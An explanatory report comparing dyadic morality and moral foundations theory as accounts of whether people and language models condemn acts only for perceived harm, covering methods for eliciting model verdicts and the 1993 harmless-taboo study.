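# Whether language models judge right and wrong by harm alone

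## The question, the two theories and how models are asked

Psychologists disagree about whether people condemn acts only because they see harm in them. In a standard example, a car kills a family's dog, and the family, who have heard that dog meat tastes good, cook it and eat it for dinner without hurting anyone. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) reports how adults in Brazil and the United States responded to this story. Of these adults, 45% said that someone should stop or punish the family, but only 10% could name a possible victim outside the family.

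Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce moral verdicts too. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested three OpenAI models on harmless taboos of this kind. It is less clear whether such verdicts depend only on harm or also on degradation, disloyalty and disrespect in their own right.

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) holds that people who condemn the family do see harm, even if the story stipulates that there is none. They may think of the family falling ill from the meat, for instance. On this view, an act seems wrong to the extent that it looks like an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable patient, where the patient is whoever seems able to suffer from the act.

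Moral foundations theory holds that the judge is responding to something other than harm, in this case degradation. Eating a pet is disgusting and seems to debase the people who do it, and humans have a moral sensitivity to degradation that doesn't require thinking of a victim. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) claim in *Moral Foundations Theory* that there is more than one such sensitivity, but they do not claim to know how many.

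Both camps accept that harm explains the most typical moral judgments and that moral judgment is mostly quick and intuitive. Schein and Gray also accept that people value loyalty and purity. They regard the foundations as names for varieties of value, much as genres are names for varieties of music, and they think perceived harm causes the judgments in all of them. The dispute is about what mechanism produces moral judgments, so showing that a person or a model condemns disloyalty doesn't settle it.

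### The five foundations

Graham and colleagues define a foundation as an innate readiness to learn a certain kind of moral concern. They argue that each foundation evolved because it helped our ancestors with a recurring problem in social life, and that each culture builds its own rules on top of it. The example violations below come from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of one-sentence scenarios by Clifford and colleagues, as reproduced in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*. People rate each vignette from 1 ("not at all wrong") to 5 ("extremely wrong").

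| Foundation | Problem behind it | Typical emotions | Example violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator | A zoo trainer jabs a dolphin to make it perform |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Anger, gratitude, guilt | A boy jumps the queue because his friend works there |
| Loyalty | Holding a coalition together | Group pride, rage at traitors | An ambassador, while abroad, mocks the stupidity of people back home |
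| Authority | Getting on within a hierarchy | Respect, fear | An employee undermines all of her boss's ideas in front of others |
| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | Disgust | A morgue worker eats pizza off a dead body |

Many papers call the last foundation sanctity, the name the theory's proponents have preferred since 2012. The vignettes also split care into physical and emotional care and add liberty, a candidate sixth foundation. Some studies of models therefore report seven categories, although the theory began with five.

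Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, which protect individual people from injury and cheating. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which hold groups and institutions together. This grouping is based largely on questionnaires, in which answers about one binding concern tend to correlate with answers about the others. It matters here because the two theories disagree mainly about the binding foundations. The dolphin and the people whom the boy pushed back in the queue are obvious victims, but a victim is harder to find in the pizza example.

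### What it means for a model to judge

A language model learns from human writing and has never had to avoid an infection or keep a coalition together. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* that this makes models a useful test of whether a structured morality can arise from exposure to language alone. They suggest that such a test could inform the dispute between foundations and harm, though how much is debatable. If purity turned out to be a separate concern in a model, that would show that human text carries the distinction, but not that the human mind has a separate mechanism for purity, since people might write about purity in distinctive terms while reacting to harm.

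In this report, a model "judges" an act when it is given a description of the act and produces a number, a word or a sentence that evaluates it. This does not imply that the model feels disgust or believes anything. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) similarly treat a "construct" such as morality, in a model, as a systematic pattern of responses in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing on models. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues go a little further in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, writing that models "mimic" moral judgment through text, by a process fundamentally different from human thought.

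The process itself is simple to state. A model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t}; \theta)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $x_t$ is the next token and $\theta$ stands for the numbers the model learned in training. Software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

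Language models are trained in two stages, and either could influence their moral verdicts. A base model has been through only the first, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then uses human-written examples and feedback on the model's answers to teach it to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. Because of this, a chatbot that brings up harm when a user asks about eating the dog may be reflecting its developer's training more than anything it absorbed from human writing. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps to separate the two influences, and Yu and colleagues did this for seven pairs of models.

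Many current models can also write out reasoning before they answer, and the verdict may change when they do. Schein and Gray claim that people see harm without effort and have to reason their way to harmlessness, but there's no good reason to assume that a model's immediate answer, which is produced with less computation, corresponds to a human gut reaction. A result from a model with its reasoning switched off holds for the model in that mode and may not carry over to the same model with reasoning on.

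### Ratings and yes-or-no questions

The most direct way to get a judgment is to ask for a wrongness rating, a number for how wrong an act is. Some studies ask about acceptability instead. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a seven-point scale from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable", with a sentence of explanation for each number. Ratings capture degree, and a researcher can also collect a separate harm rating for the same act and check how closely the two correlate, which provides much of the evidence needed to resolve the dispute. But a rating doesn't show the reason for the judgment, so a 3 for the dog family looks the same as a 3 for a petty theft.

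Ratings seem fairly steady, at least on dilemmas. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten leading models to rate 20 moral dilemmas, rewording the question, changing the scale and reversing its ends. Huang asked each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. A model's position on a dilemma, measured from −1 to 1, typically varied by about 0.14 across these equivalent forms.

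Yes-or-no questions did much worse. A model's answer can be affected by the words "yes" and "no" and by the order in which they are printed, as well as by its verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, tended to answer "no" whether Huang asked if it approved of a course of action or if it opposed it. This bias measured −0.91 on a scale where −1 is the maximum, with −0.70 due to the word itself and −0.21 to a preference for the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no such bias, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, it favored whichever letter stood for "yes" by 0.42. On a close case, a model like that could agree that the family did wrong and, in another conversation, agree that what they did was acceptable. Turning on reasoning changed the mix of these biases but did not eliminate them.

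### Forced choices and first-token probabilities

In a forced choice, a model must say which of two acts is worse. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed models two vignettes from different moral foundations and told them to reply with only the number of the morally worse one. This method can test whether a model gives betrayal more weight than cruelty, but it does not show how wrong the model considers either act or whether it would object to either on its own. It also mixes the kind of violation with its severity, because a model may judge a vicious assault worse than a mild betrayal simply for being more severe.

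Forcing a model to choose can also produce a preference it would not otherwise state. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "equal" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. The order of the options also matters. Wasson and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders, for five models at six levels of severity, and in 26 of those 30 cases the pattern of preferences changed with the order alone.

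They did not wait for the models' written replies. They read the probabilities that each model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token, and rescaled the pair to add up to one:

$$P(\text{first act worse}) = \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_2}$$

The probability a model gives each answer shows how strongly it favors one, which its choice alone does not. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 both make "1" the likelier answer, but the first is nearly a tie. With human subjects, a researcher would have to ask the same question many times to estimate that figure. Researchers often had no good alternative to using these probabilities with older base models, which, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains, followed instructions too poorly for their written answers to be interpretable.

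The method has fairly serious drawbacks. It needs access to the probabilities, which Anthropic does not provide for Claude, so Wasson and colleagues had to leave Claude out. They also had to switch reasoning off, and they acknowledge that treating a first-token probability as a preference is an assumption. That assumption can be wrong. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that in post-trained models, first-token probabilities do not match the text answers. If a model is about to begin with "My answer is", the probability of "1" as the first token is a poor guide to the answer it will give.

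Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting a closed answer out of a model. They simulated voters' answers to political surveys, so the results bear only indirectly on moral judgment. They reversed and relabelled the answer options and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For their largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and its text was then classified.

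Trivial changes to a prompt can alter the result, whatever the method. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review, cites a case in which such changes shifted the rate for a single moral foundation by as much as 164%. Asking a question only once, in one wording, therefore gives weak evidence either way.

### Written justifications and internal activations

Free text is a good way to measure a model's verdict. Huang had models state their decision on each dilemma in their own words, and a second model recorded which course they had chosen. Two different recording models gave the same result for 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and the decisions closely matched the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.

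A model's justification shows which considerations it mentions, such as a victim, disgust at the meal or respect for the dog, but not whether those considerations produced the verdict. Psychologists face the same problem with people. When someone defends a condemnation by pointing to harm, the harm may have driven the judgment, as Schein and Gray hold, or the person may have thought of it afterwards. Models write from left to right, so an explanation that follows a rating cannot have helped to produce it. Reasoning that comes before the rating can influence it, but may still leave out other things that did.

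The remaining method looks inside the network. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Yu and colleagues fed in vignettes for each foundation and recorded the activations at the last token. To find a direction for purity, they averaged the activations over purity vignettes and subtracted the average over a contrasting set:

$$v_{\text{purity}} = \bar{h}_{\text{purity}} - \bar{h}_{\text{contrast}}$$

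They then scaled $v$ to length one. The purity score of a new text with activations $h$ is $v \cdot h$, which measures how far $h$ points along $v$. Researchers use steering to test whether this direction affects what the model writes. They add a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model is running, $h' = h + \alpha v$, and see whether the answers change.

This can detect distinctions that don't show in the answers. A model might give two acts the same 4 for wrongness while its network represents them quite differently. Outputs alone also cannot distinguish an organised set of moral concepts from skilled imitation of moral phrases, which is the main reason Yu and colleagues give for looking inside. But the method needs access to the network itself, so it mostly covers models whose weights anyone can download (theirs had between 7 and 70 billion parameters) and not the leading commercial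 systems. A direction also picks up whatever its examples have in common, and purity vignettes tend to be about corpses, sex and strange food, so a direction that separates purity from care might partly track subject matter. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk, but don't remove it, by using breaches of ordinary social norms, written in the same format, as one of their contrasts. Steering would not fully rule it out either, since pushing a model toward the topic of corpses could also change its verdicts.

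## Dyadic morality, or wrongness as harm done by an agent to a patient

Whether a harm rating, or a direction in a network's activations, supports dyadic morality depends on what the theory means by harm. Schein and Gray's definition is narrower than the everyday one in that it requires an intentional agent. A landslide that damages a village doesn't count as harm unless someone thinks that God or a mining company brought it about. Their definition is also wider in that the damage can be to a soul or to society, and the person judging only has to perceive it.

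Schein and Gray open their 2018 paper with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." The word "gished" means nothing, so nobody can have learned that gishing is wrong, but more than 80% of people judge acts like this immoral. The sentence contains little besides an agent who means to act, a patient who suffers and an implied link between the two. Schein and Gray think people respond to the same structure when they judge real acts.

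### Norms, negative feeling and perceived harm

In Schein and Gray's theory, an act seems immoral if it does all three of these things: breaks a norm, arouses negative feeling and seems harmful. Handing a stranger a million dollars breaks a norm, in the sense that nobody expects it, but it doesn't feel bad. A man who spits in his own soup at a restaurant before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners. Schein and Gray think this isn't immoral either, because it harms nobody.

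They concede that people would call the soup-spitter's behavior "wrong". But people also call misspelling a word "wrong", so ratings of how "wrong" an act is may mix moral condemnation with other kinds of disapproval. They therefore want researchers to also collect ratings of how unpleasant and how weird the act is, and to control for both.

The ingredients also affect one another. Disgust makes people more likely to see harm, and seeing harm usually feels bad. Once people treat an act as a moral matter, norms and emotions can strengthen their condemnation, so two equally harmful acts may not seem equally wrong. The central prediction, that acts seem immoral to the extent that they seem harmful, is therefore only approximate. Schein and Gray call it a statistical relation and expect only rare, unstable exceptions that people maintain through effortful reasoning.

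Proponents of dyadic morality argue that perceived harm comes in degrees. In one of their examples, consensual sex between siblings involves more potential harm than watching a film together and less than stabbing out a sibling's eyes. They object to studies that sort acts into "harmful" and "harmless" and then treat any condemnation of the "harmless" acts as evidence that people condemn acts for reasons other than harm, because slight perceived harm could explain mild condemnation.

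Perceived harm also varies from judge to judge. Schein and Gray describe two turkey farmers interviewed by the writer Jonathan Safran Foer. One kept his birds in tiny cages and regarded farming as pure economics, while the other saw a rich mental life in his turkeys and abhorred the idea of hurting them. So an experimenter can write that an act hurts nobody but can't make the participants see it that way.

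### Mind perception and moral typecasting

The farmers disagree about what a turkey can feel, and according to the theory, many moral disagreements come from differences of this kind. Psychologists use the term mind perception for the way people attribute mental capacities to others. Gray and his colleagues find that people do this along two dimensions. One is agency, the capacity to plan and act, which makes someone a candidate for blame. The other is experience, the capacity to feel, which makes someone a candidate for protection. People see adults as having both, puppies and young children as having mostly experience, and God and Google as having mostly agency.

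Dyadic morality predicts that people will condemn an act most strongly when an obvious agent obviously harms an obvious patient, as when a chief executive hits a two-year-old across the face. Hardly anyone condemns a one-year-old for squashing an ant, because toddlers seem to have little agency and ants seem to have little capacity for experience. People can apply the same template to abortion and reach opposite verdicts if one sees a vulnerable child and the other sees a mass of cells.

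An adult seems able both to act and to suffer, but in a moral situation people tend to see him as doing one or the other. This is called moral typecasting, by analogy with actors who always get the same kind of part. During the AIDS epidemic, observers' sympathy for HIV-positive men depended on whether they saw a helpless sick man or someone responsible for his own misfortune. Heroes and villains are both seen as agents, so both seem relatively insensitive to pain. When victims do wrong, people tend to blame them less than they blame heroes. Schein and Gray also use typecasting to explain why some observers blame rape victims. These observers see the woman as having caused the assault, and the more responsible she seems to them, the less they see her as suffering.

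### From harm to wrongness and back

Schein and Gray think that people classify acts as immoral much as they classify animals as birds. People compare an animal with a template of typical features rather than checking a list of necessary conditions, and a robin matches the template better than an ostrich does. In dyadic comparison, people compare an act with the template of an agent harming a patient, and a closer match should produce a stronger and faster judgment.

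The speed prediction has some support. In *The Unifying Moral Dyad* (2015), Schein and Gray timed people as they classified acts. Participants took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder and rape as harmful, 700 for adultery and abuse, 800 for prostitution and lying, and 850 for disrespect and gossip. They were also quicker to call an act immoral if it was more harmful, even after the researchers controlled for how negative the act was in general. A template would produce this pattern, but murder is also a clearer example of wrongdoing than gossip on almost any theory.

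Influence also runs the other way through dyadic completion, in which people who perceive only part of the template fill in the rest. The missing part may be an agent, as when people who have suffered a disaster attribute it to God. It may be the causal link. In *Culpable Causation* (1992), for example, Alicke found that people held a driver more responsible for a crash if he was rushing home to hide cocaine than if he had an innocent reason to hurry. The missing part may also be the patient, which is the most important case for harmless wrongs. Someone who condemns flag burning may come to see a victim, perhaps the nation or its children.

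Comparison and completion form a feedback loop. An act that seems slightly harmful seems slightly wrong, which makes it seem more harmful, and so on. Schein and Gray use this loop to explain how a matter of taste becomes a moral issue, as smoking did once people worried about children breathing the smoke. They also predict that acts become moral issues more easily than they stop being moral issues, because people who already condemn an act will tend to see another harm in it if someone disproves the first.

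If the loop starts with a judgment that an act is wrong, something other than the completed victim must have produced that judgment. Schein and Gray allow that a faint perception of harm may have been enough for a weak judgment, or that someone may have taught the person that the act is wrong. A judgment taught this way seems not to depend on harm, at least at first. They answer that it will persist as an intuition only to the extent that the person comes to associate the act with harm. As evidence they cite Rottman and colleagues (2015), who taught seven-year-olds that arbitrary acts, such as covering one's head with sticks, were "just wrong", after which the children linked those acts to harm. Children who were instead told that the acts were harmful judged them immoral, and still did three months later.

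### Many values, one mechanism

Schein and Gray fit people who care about chastity or tradition into their harm-based theory by arguing that such people see harm where others don't. For instance, most people would agree that teenage sex goes against the value of chastity, but they disagree about whether this is a moral matter. Those who think it is point to disease and a damaged capacity for intimacy as harms.

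People's beliefs about the world can lead them to see a victim where an outsider would not. The Brahmans whom the anthropologist Richard Shweder studied strongly condemn an eldest son who eats chicken after his father's funeral. They believe that the son's vegetarian diet purifies his father of "death pollution", and that by eating chicken he condemns his father's soul to eternal suffering. An outsider unaware of this belief might classify the act as a breach of purity. A value can also serve as an intermediary, when people believe that an act damages the value and that concrete suffering follows. One of Shweder's informants said that a widow who ate "hot" food would lose her sanctity and then suffer for it. Schein and Gray acknowledged in 2018 that nobody had tested the idea of intermediaries.

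To show how much variety one template permits, they suppose that a culture recognizes 5 kinds of agent, 20 kinds of damaging act and 15 kinds of patient. These combine into 1,500 kinds of moral violation, far more than five foundations. They compare this with baking, in which the same flour, sugar and salt go into scones and pancakes.

Schein and Gray deny that each kind of concern has its own mechanism. Haidt has compared the foundations to taste buds, but they object that pure sugar doesn't taste salty, whereas judgments of the different foundations overlap heavily. In one of their 2015 studies, ratings of violations from all five foundations formed a single scale with a reliability of 0.89, where 1 would mean perfect consistency among the items. This counts against a theory of wholly separate mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the ratings have harm in common. Some people judge everything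 more harshly than others do, and this alone would make the ratings correlate.

Proponents of moral foundations theory also say they never proposed wholly separate mechanisms. In a 2015 reply on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto wrote that they insist only on an innate readiness to moralize several classes of concern. This version of the theory can accommodate an act that seems both degrading and harmful. Schein and Gray answered in 2018 that it is too weak to refute. Critics make the same objection to a concept of harm that includes harm to souls and social order.

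### Varshney's formula

Schein and Gray state their theory in words and diagrams. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, puts it into equations, so that a computer could calculate a verdict from ratings of the agent, the patient and the act. Perceived wrongness $W$ depends on a product:

$$W \propto f(\text{intentionality}_A \times \text{vulnerability}_P \times \text{causality}_H)$$

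Here $A$ is the agent, $P$ is the patient and $H$ is the harm that connects them. Some invented ratings illustrate how the product behaves when each factor ranges from 0 to 1 and $f$ is left out.

| Act | Intentionality | Vulnerability | Causality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking a dog | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Kicking a robot | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Eating a dead dog, no victim perceived | 0.9 | 0 | any | 0 |
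| Eating a dead dog, family might fall ill | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.16 |

The two kicks differ only in how vulnerable the target seems, and this makes kicking the dog eight times as wrong as kicking the robot. Because the ratings are multiplied, a zero for any of them makes the wrongness zero, which is why damaging a rock isn't immoral. Averaging the three ratings would instead give 0.87 for the dog and 0.63 for the robot. Researchers could test whether people multiply or average by varying the factors separately. If people multiply, a victim's vulnerability should matter more when the agent acts on purpose.

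Eating the dead dog scores zero until completion supplies a victim. Varshney represents completion as an operator that takes whatever the judge observes and returns both an agent and a patient:

$$\mathcal{C}(O) \to \{A, P\}$$

The equation doesn't determine who the patient is or how vulnerable they are. The 0.6 and 0.3 in the last row are guesses, and other guesses would give almost any score. A study using the formula would have to measure these values independently of the wrongness rating.

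Typecasting appears as an inverse relation, $A \propto 1/P$. Here $A$ and $P$ must be perceptions of the same individual, since someone who seems more of an agent seems less of a patient. If $A$ were the kicker's intentionality and $P$ the dog's vulnerability, $A \times P$ would be constant and wrongness would depend on causality alone. A bad outcome can also raise the intentionality rating that goes into the product. People say that a chief executive who cares only about profit harmed the environment intentionally if his program damages it, but they don't say that he helped it intentionally if the program happens to benefit it.

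Varshney calls the multiplication a placeholder and later refines it, raising the product to a power $\alpha$ and scaling the result by a weight $k$:

$$W = k(A \times P \times H)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ represents a community's sensitivity to wrongdoing. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the two kicks score 0.80 and 0.28, which keeps their order but narrows the gap. The weight $k$ is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it can be larger for acts that break a sacred taboo. Two acts with the same intentionality, vulnerability and causality could then differ in wrongness because of the kind of act they are, which is close to what moral foundations theory holds. Schein and Gray could attribute the difference to norms and negative feeling, but neither is a separate term in the product. Even a large $k$ can't make a victimless act wrong, though, because the product it multiplies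 is zero.

Varshney proposes that language models could supply the ratings that go into the formula, but does not test the theory or defend it against its rivals, so none of this is evidence about how people judge.

### Do people see victims in harmless wrongs?

The main evidence for completion comes from Gray, Schein and Ward (2014), who report five studies in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*. In one, people rated how immoral various acts were and to what extent each had a victim. The acts were plainly harmful, such as murder, plainly harmless, such as taking the bus, or supposedly harmless wrongs, such as rubbing feces on a Bible. The half of participants who had to answer quickly and go with their gut perceived more harm than the half who had plenty of time and were told to think carefully. This counts against the view that people condemn an act first and then work out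 a victim to justify themselves, since that should take time.

Two more of the studies found that harmless wrongs activate concepts of harm. The remaining two tested whether thinking about such acts changes how people perceive suffering elsewhere. After reading about acts such as desecrating a Bible, participants saw more suffering in pictures of children, but not more boredom. After reading about burning a flag or having sex with a store-bought chicken, they rated unrelated injuries as more painful but didn't find Chinese characters more unpleasant. The boredom and character ratings served as controls, since they should probably have shifted too if the stories had merely put people in a bad mood.

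Completion runs from wrongness to harm. The studies are good evidence that condemning an act quickly brings harm to mind, but they don't show that harm was the reason for the condemnation. Haidt, Graham and Ditto say in their SPSP reply that they like and accept the claims about completion and see no conflict between them and moral foundations theory. A separate sense of degradation could produce the judgment, and the victim could come to mind a moment later.

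The 1993 study by Haidt and colleagues, which included the story of the family and their dog, gives some sense of how often people name a victim when asked outright. For a story about a brother and sister, which Schein and Gray describe as consensual incest, 64% of adults thought the act deserved punishment and 59% identified a victim. Those figures are about as close as one could expect if dyadic morality were right. The match was much poorer for the dog story, where far more people wanted someone to stop or punish the family than could name a victim outside it. This gap is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because the count of victims leaves out anyone who thought the family had harmed themselves, but it hardly supports the theory.

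Experiments with nonsense verbs come closer to testing whether harm causes condemnation. Hester, Payne and Gray (2017) varied one element of a sentence at a time. John either gished or gished Mary, he did so intentionally or by accident, and Mary either cried or laughed. Adding a patient, an intention or suffering each increased condemnation, and participants had to answer under time pressure. Because the experimenters controlled these elements, the condemnation can't have produced them. But both theories agree that intentional harm is enough to make an act seem wrong. They disagree about whether anything else is enough, and these experiments can't settle that because the experimenters removed every other moral feature from the sentences.

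Disgust is the obvious candidate. Schein, Ritter and Gray, in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, report three studies in which people rated how disgusting, harmful and immoral various acts were. They used mediation analysis, which asks whether one variable is related to another by way of a third. In simplified form, it fits the equation

$$\text{immorality} = c'\,\text{disgust} + b\,\text{harm}$$

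and checks whether $c'$, the contribution of disgust once harm is in the equation, is smaller than the contribution of disgust on its own. In many cases $c'$ fell to about zero, even for supposedly harmless purity violations. This fits the theory's account of cleaning up a baby's diarrhea, which is disgusting but not immoral because it does no harm. Anger and weirdness also helped to predict condemnation.

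Completion weakens this result. If judging an act wrong makes it seem more harmful, harm ratings will closely follow immorality ratings whatever produced the judgment, and $b$ will be large even if harm played no part in the judgment. Suppose disgust alone causes someone to condemn an act, and the condemnation then raises their harm rating. Including that rating in the equation would shrink $c'$ because the rating contains information about the verdict. A mediation analysis of ratings collected at one time can't distinguish this from what Schein and colleagues propose.

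### Liberals and conservatives

Research on moral foundations has reported that conservatives give more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and purity. *The Unifying Moral Dyad* contains seven studies in which Schein and Gray tried to show that the two groups still share a single moral template. In the simplest, 100 people wrote down the first morally wrong act that came to mind. Schein and Gray classified more than 90% of the answers, from liberals and conservatives alike, as harm, including murder, stealing, adultery and abuse. That figure depends on the coding, because stealing could equally be an example of unfairness and adultery of disloyalty. It shows that people think first of acts with victims, but it is much weaker evidence of which feature of those acts they object to.

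Another study made participants choose which of two violations was worse. For example, they might choose between burning the national flag in private, a breach of loyalty, and signing a secret pledge to hire only people of one's own race, a breach of fairness. Conservatives judged the disloyal acts more harshly than liberals did, but they also saw them as more harmful, and Schein and Gray argue that this difference in perceived harm explains the harsher judgments. The ratings alone are equally consistent with the reverse explanation, that condemning disloyalty makes it seem harmful.

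A third study used an implicit association test, in which researchers infer how closely people associate two ideas from how quickly they sort words into categories. Participants sorted words for impure acts (incest, bestiality and prostitution) along with words for harm and for disloyalty. The more strongly someone associated impurity with immorality, the more closely they associated impurity with harm as opposed to disloyalty, whatever their politics. Schein and Gray chose disloyalty as the comparison because moral foundations theory groups it with purity. But according to the theory, people condemn incest because it is degrading, and a test that includes only harm and disloyalty can't show whether people associate impurity more closely with harm than with degradation.

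Haidt, Graham and Ditto also object to the statistics. The samples ranged from 79 to 111 people, and Schein and Gray counted everyone who wasn't a liberal, including moderates, as a conservative. They then treated the scarcity of significant differences between the groups as support for a shared template. With 100 people split evenly, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a little under 0.6 standard deviations, but it will often miss smaller ones. Adding moderates to the conservative group would tend to shrink any gap.

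Haidt, Graham and Ditto's more basic complaint in the SPSP reply is that the paper's claim changes between the introduction and the tests. The introduction makes the bold claim that people understand all morality through harm, but the studies test whether harm is "central", which in practice means more common, important or accessible than other concerns. They agree that judgments of harm are more common, certainly in Western cultures, and admit that their own writing sometimes implied that all the foundations mattered equally. They add that fairness kept emerging in the data as a separate concern. The studies support the modest claim fairly well, but a moral foundations theorist can also accept it.

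### Acts that fit the template badly

Some acts seem wrong even though the agent intends no damage or the damage never happens. Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, a reply to an earlier statement of the theory, praise its simplicity but doubt that it can account for several documented features of moral judgment, including how people judge negligence. Most people who drive home after a few drinks don't hurt anyone or intend to. Schein and Gray answer that observers imagine the crash that could have happened and condemn the driver for potential harm. This is plausible for drunk driving, but it means that $H$ in Varshney's formula has to cover imagined damage as well as real damage. Otherwise, a shot that missed without anyone noticing would score zero.

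Judgments of character raise a different problem, because people think worse of a man who beats a cat than of a man who beats a woman, even though they consider beating the woman the worse act. Schein and Gray suggest that judgments of character are about someone's general capacity to do harm. In the original study, participants did think the cat-beater more likely to enjoy other people's suffering and less likely to help a homeless person.

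People also approve of some deliberate harm, including killing in war and the punishment of criminals. Schein and Gray suggest that people may deny that an enemy can suffer, feel no empathy for him, or believe that killing him protects more people than it hurts. Each of these explanations probably applies in some cases. Critics offer the simpler explanation that people condemn harm only when it seems unjust. Words such as "harmful" and "cruel" often imply injustice, so a strong correlation between ratings of harm and ratings of wrongness may not show whether people are responding to harm or to injustice.

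Schein and Gray say the least tested part of their theory is the claim that it holds across cultures. Buchtel and colleagues (2015), in *Immorality East and West*, found that Chinese participants associated immorality more with uncivilized behavior than with harm. As Schein and Gray describe the results, participants rated refusing to give up a bus seat to an elderly person as more immoral than murdering that person. Schein and Gray wonder whether the study measured something closer to politeness, and such a strange ranking does suggest a problem with the translation or the question. But they would need independent evidence of that problem, because if researchers excluded judgments as not moral whenever they didn't follow harm, no culture could provide a counterexample.

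## Purity, loyalty and authority as separate moral concerns

Moral foundations theory grew out of research in cultures where people did not seem to condemn acts according to the harm they caused. Shweder concluded from his interviews in India and the United States that people moralize in three ways. The ethics of autonomy deals with harm, rights and justice, the ethics of community with duty and respect, and the ethics of divinity with sin and pollution. Drawing on this observation about cultures, Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 that the human mind has four innate "intuitive ethics", concerned with suffering, reciprocity, hierarchy and purity. The theory's proponents later divided hierarchy into loyalty and authority, which made five foundations.

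### How separate the foundations are supposed to be

Haidt and Joseph suggested that a real moral foundation should appear in many cultures, produce an immediate emotional response, be common in people's judgments of others, have some biological basis and have plausibly helped our ancestors. Researchers have since proposed liberty, honor, ownership and honesty as candidates. Finding a sixth foundation or splitting fairness in two would therefore not refute the theory, but showing that purity, loyalty and authority are only varieties of perceived harm would.

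The evidence needed to show that these concerns are separate depends on what "separate" means. In the strong sense, each foundation has its own module of the kind the philosopher Jerry Fodor described, a mechanism that processes one kind of input in isolation from the rest of the mind. A purity module would detect degradation and produce a moral judgment whether or not the act also seemed harmful. Haidt, Graham and Ditto defend a weaker sense in their SPSP reply, drawing on the anthropologists Dan Sperber and Larry Hirschfeld, who treat a module as a starting point for learning. In this sense, purity and harm are distinct concerns that can overlap, correlate and influence each other.

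The weak reading still conflicts with dyadic morality. It implies that degradation, disloyalty and disrespect add to how wrong an act seems, beyond its perceived harm, whereas Schein and Gray expect them to add almost nothing. But the weak reading is much harder to test than the strong one.

Whether the foundations are innate is a separate question. Critics have found that people's scores on them are less heritable than their political ideology, and that ideology predicts later scores but scores don't predict later ideology. These findings count against the idea that the foundations shape people's politics. They don't settle whether purity is separate from harm, since people could learn a separate concern from their culture.

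### The 1993 study of harmless taboos

The story of the family who ate their dog comes from a study in which Haidt and colleagues interviewed 360 people to learn whether anyone would treat an act as a moral violation while agreeing that it hurt nobody. The interviews took place in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the wealthy south and Recife in the poor northeast. In each city, they interviewed 60 people of high social status and 60 of low status, and half of each group were children. The high-status adults were university students, while the low-status adults included people walking past a McDonald's in West Philadelphia, maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre, and night-school students in Recife.

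Besides the dog story, adults heard four others that the researchers had designed to be offensive but harmless:

- A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags.
- A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, and then doesn't because he is busy.
- A brother and sister kiss passionately in a secret hiding place.
- A man buys a dead chicken every week, has sex with it, then cooks it and eats it.

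Children didn't hear the chicken story. The Philadelphia school board refused to allow the kissing story in its public schools, so the researchers replaced it there with one about a boy who makes himself vomit to eat more candy. For comparison, everyone heard about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him, a boy who ignores his school's uniform rule, and a man who eats with his hands.

After each story, the interviewer asked how wrong the act was and why, whether it hurt anyone, and whether seeing it would bother the participant. To measure moral condemnation, the interviewer also asked whether someone should stop or punish the actor, and whether the act would be wrong even in a country where people did it very often. The second question separates moral rules from local customs. The table gives the adults' answers, averaged over the five stories. The "harmless" columns include only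 cases where the participant said that nobody was hurt but that seeing the act would bother them.

| Adults | Stop or punish, all cases | Stop or punish, "harmless" cases | Wrong everywhere, all cases | Wrong everywhere, "harmless" cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 63% | 65% | 70% | 76% |
| Recife, high status | 35% | 47% | 26% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre, low status | 57% | 60% | 64% | 79% |
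| Porto Alegre, high status | 34% | 41% | 29% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, low status | 63% | 78% | 63% | 60% |
| Philadelphia, high status | 19% | 16% | 14% | 10% |

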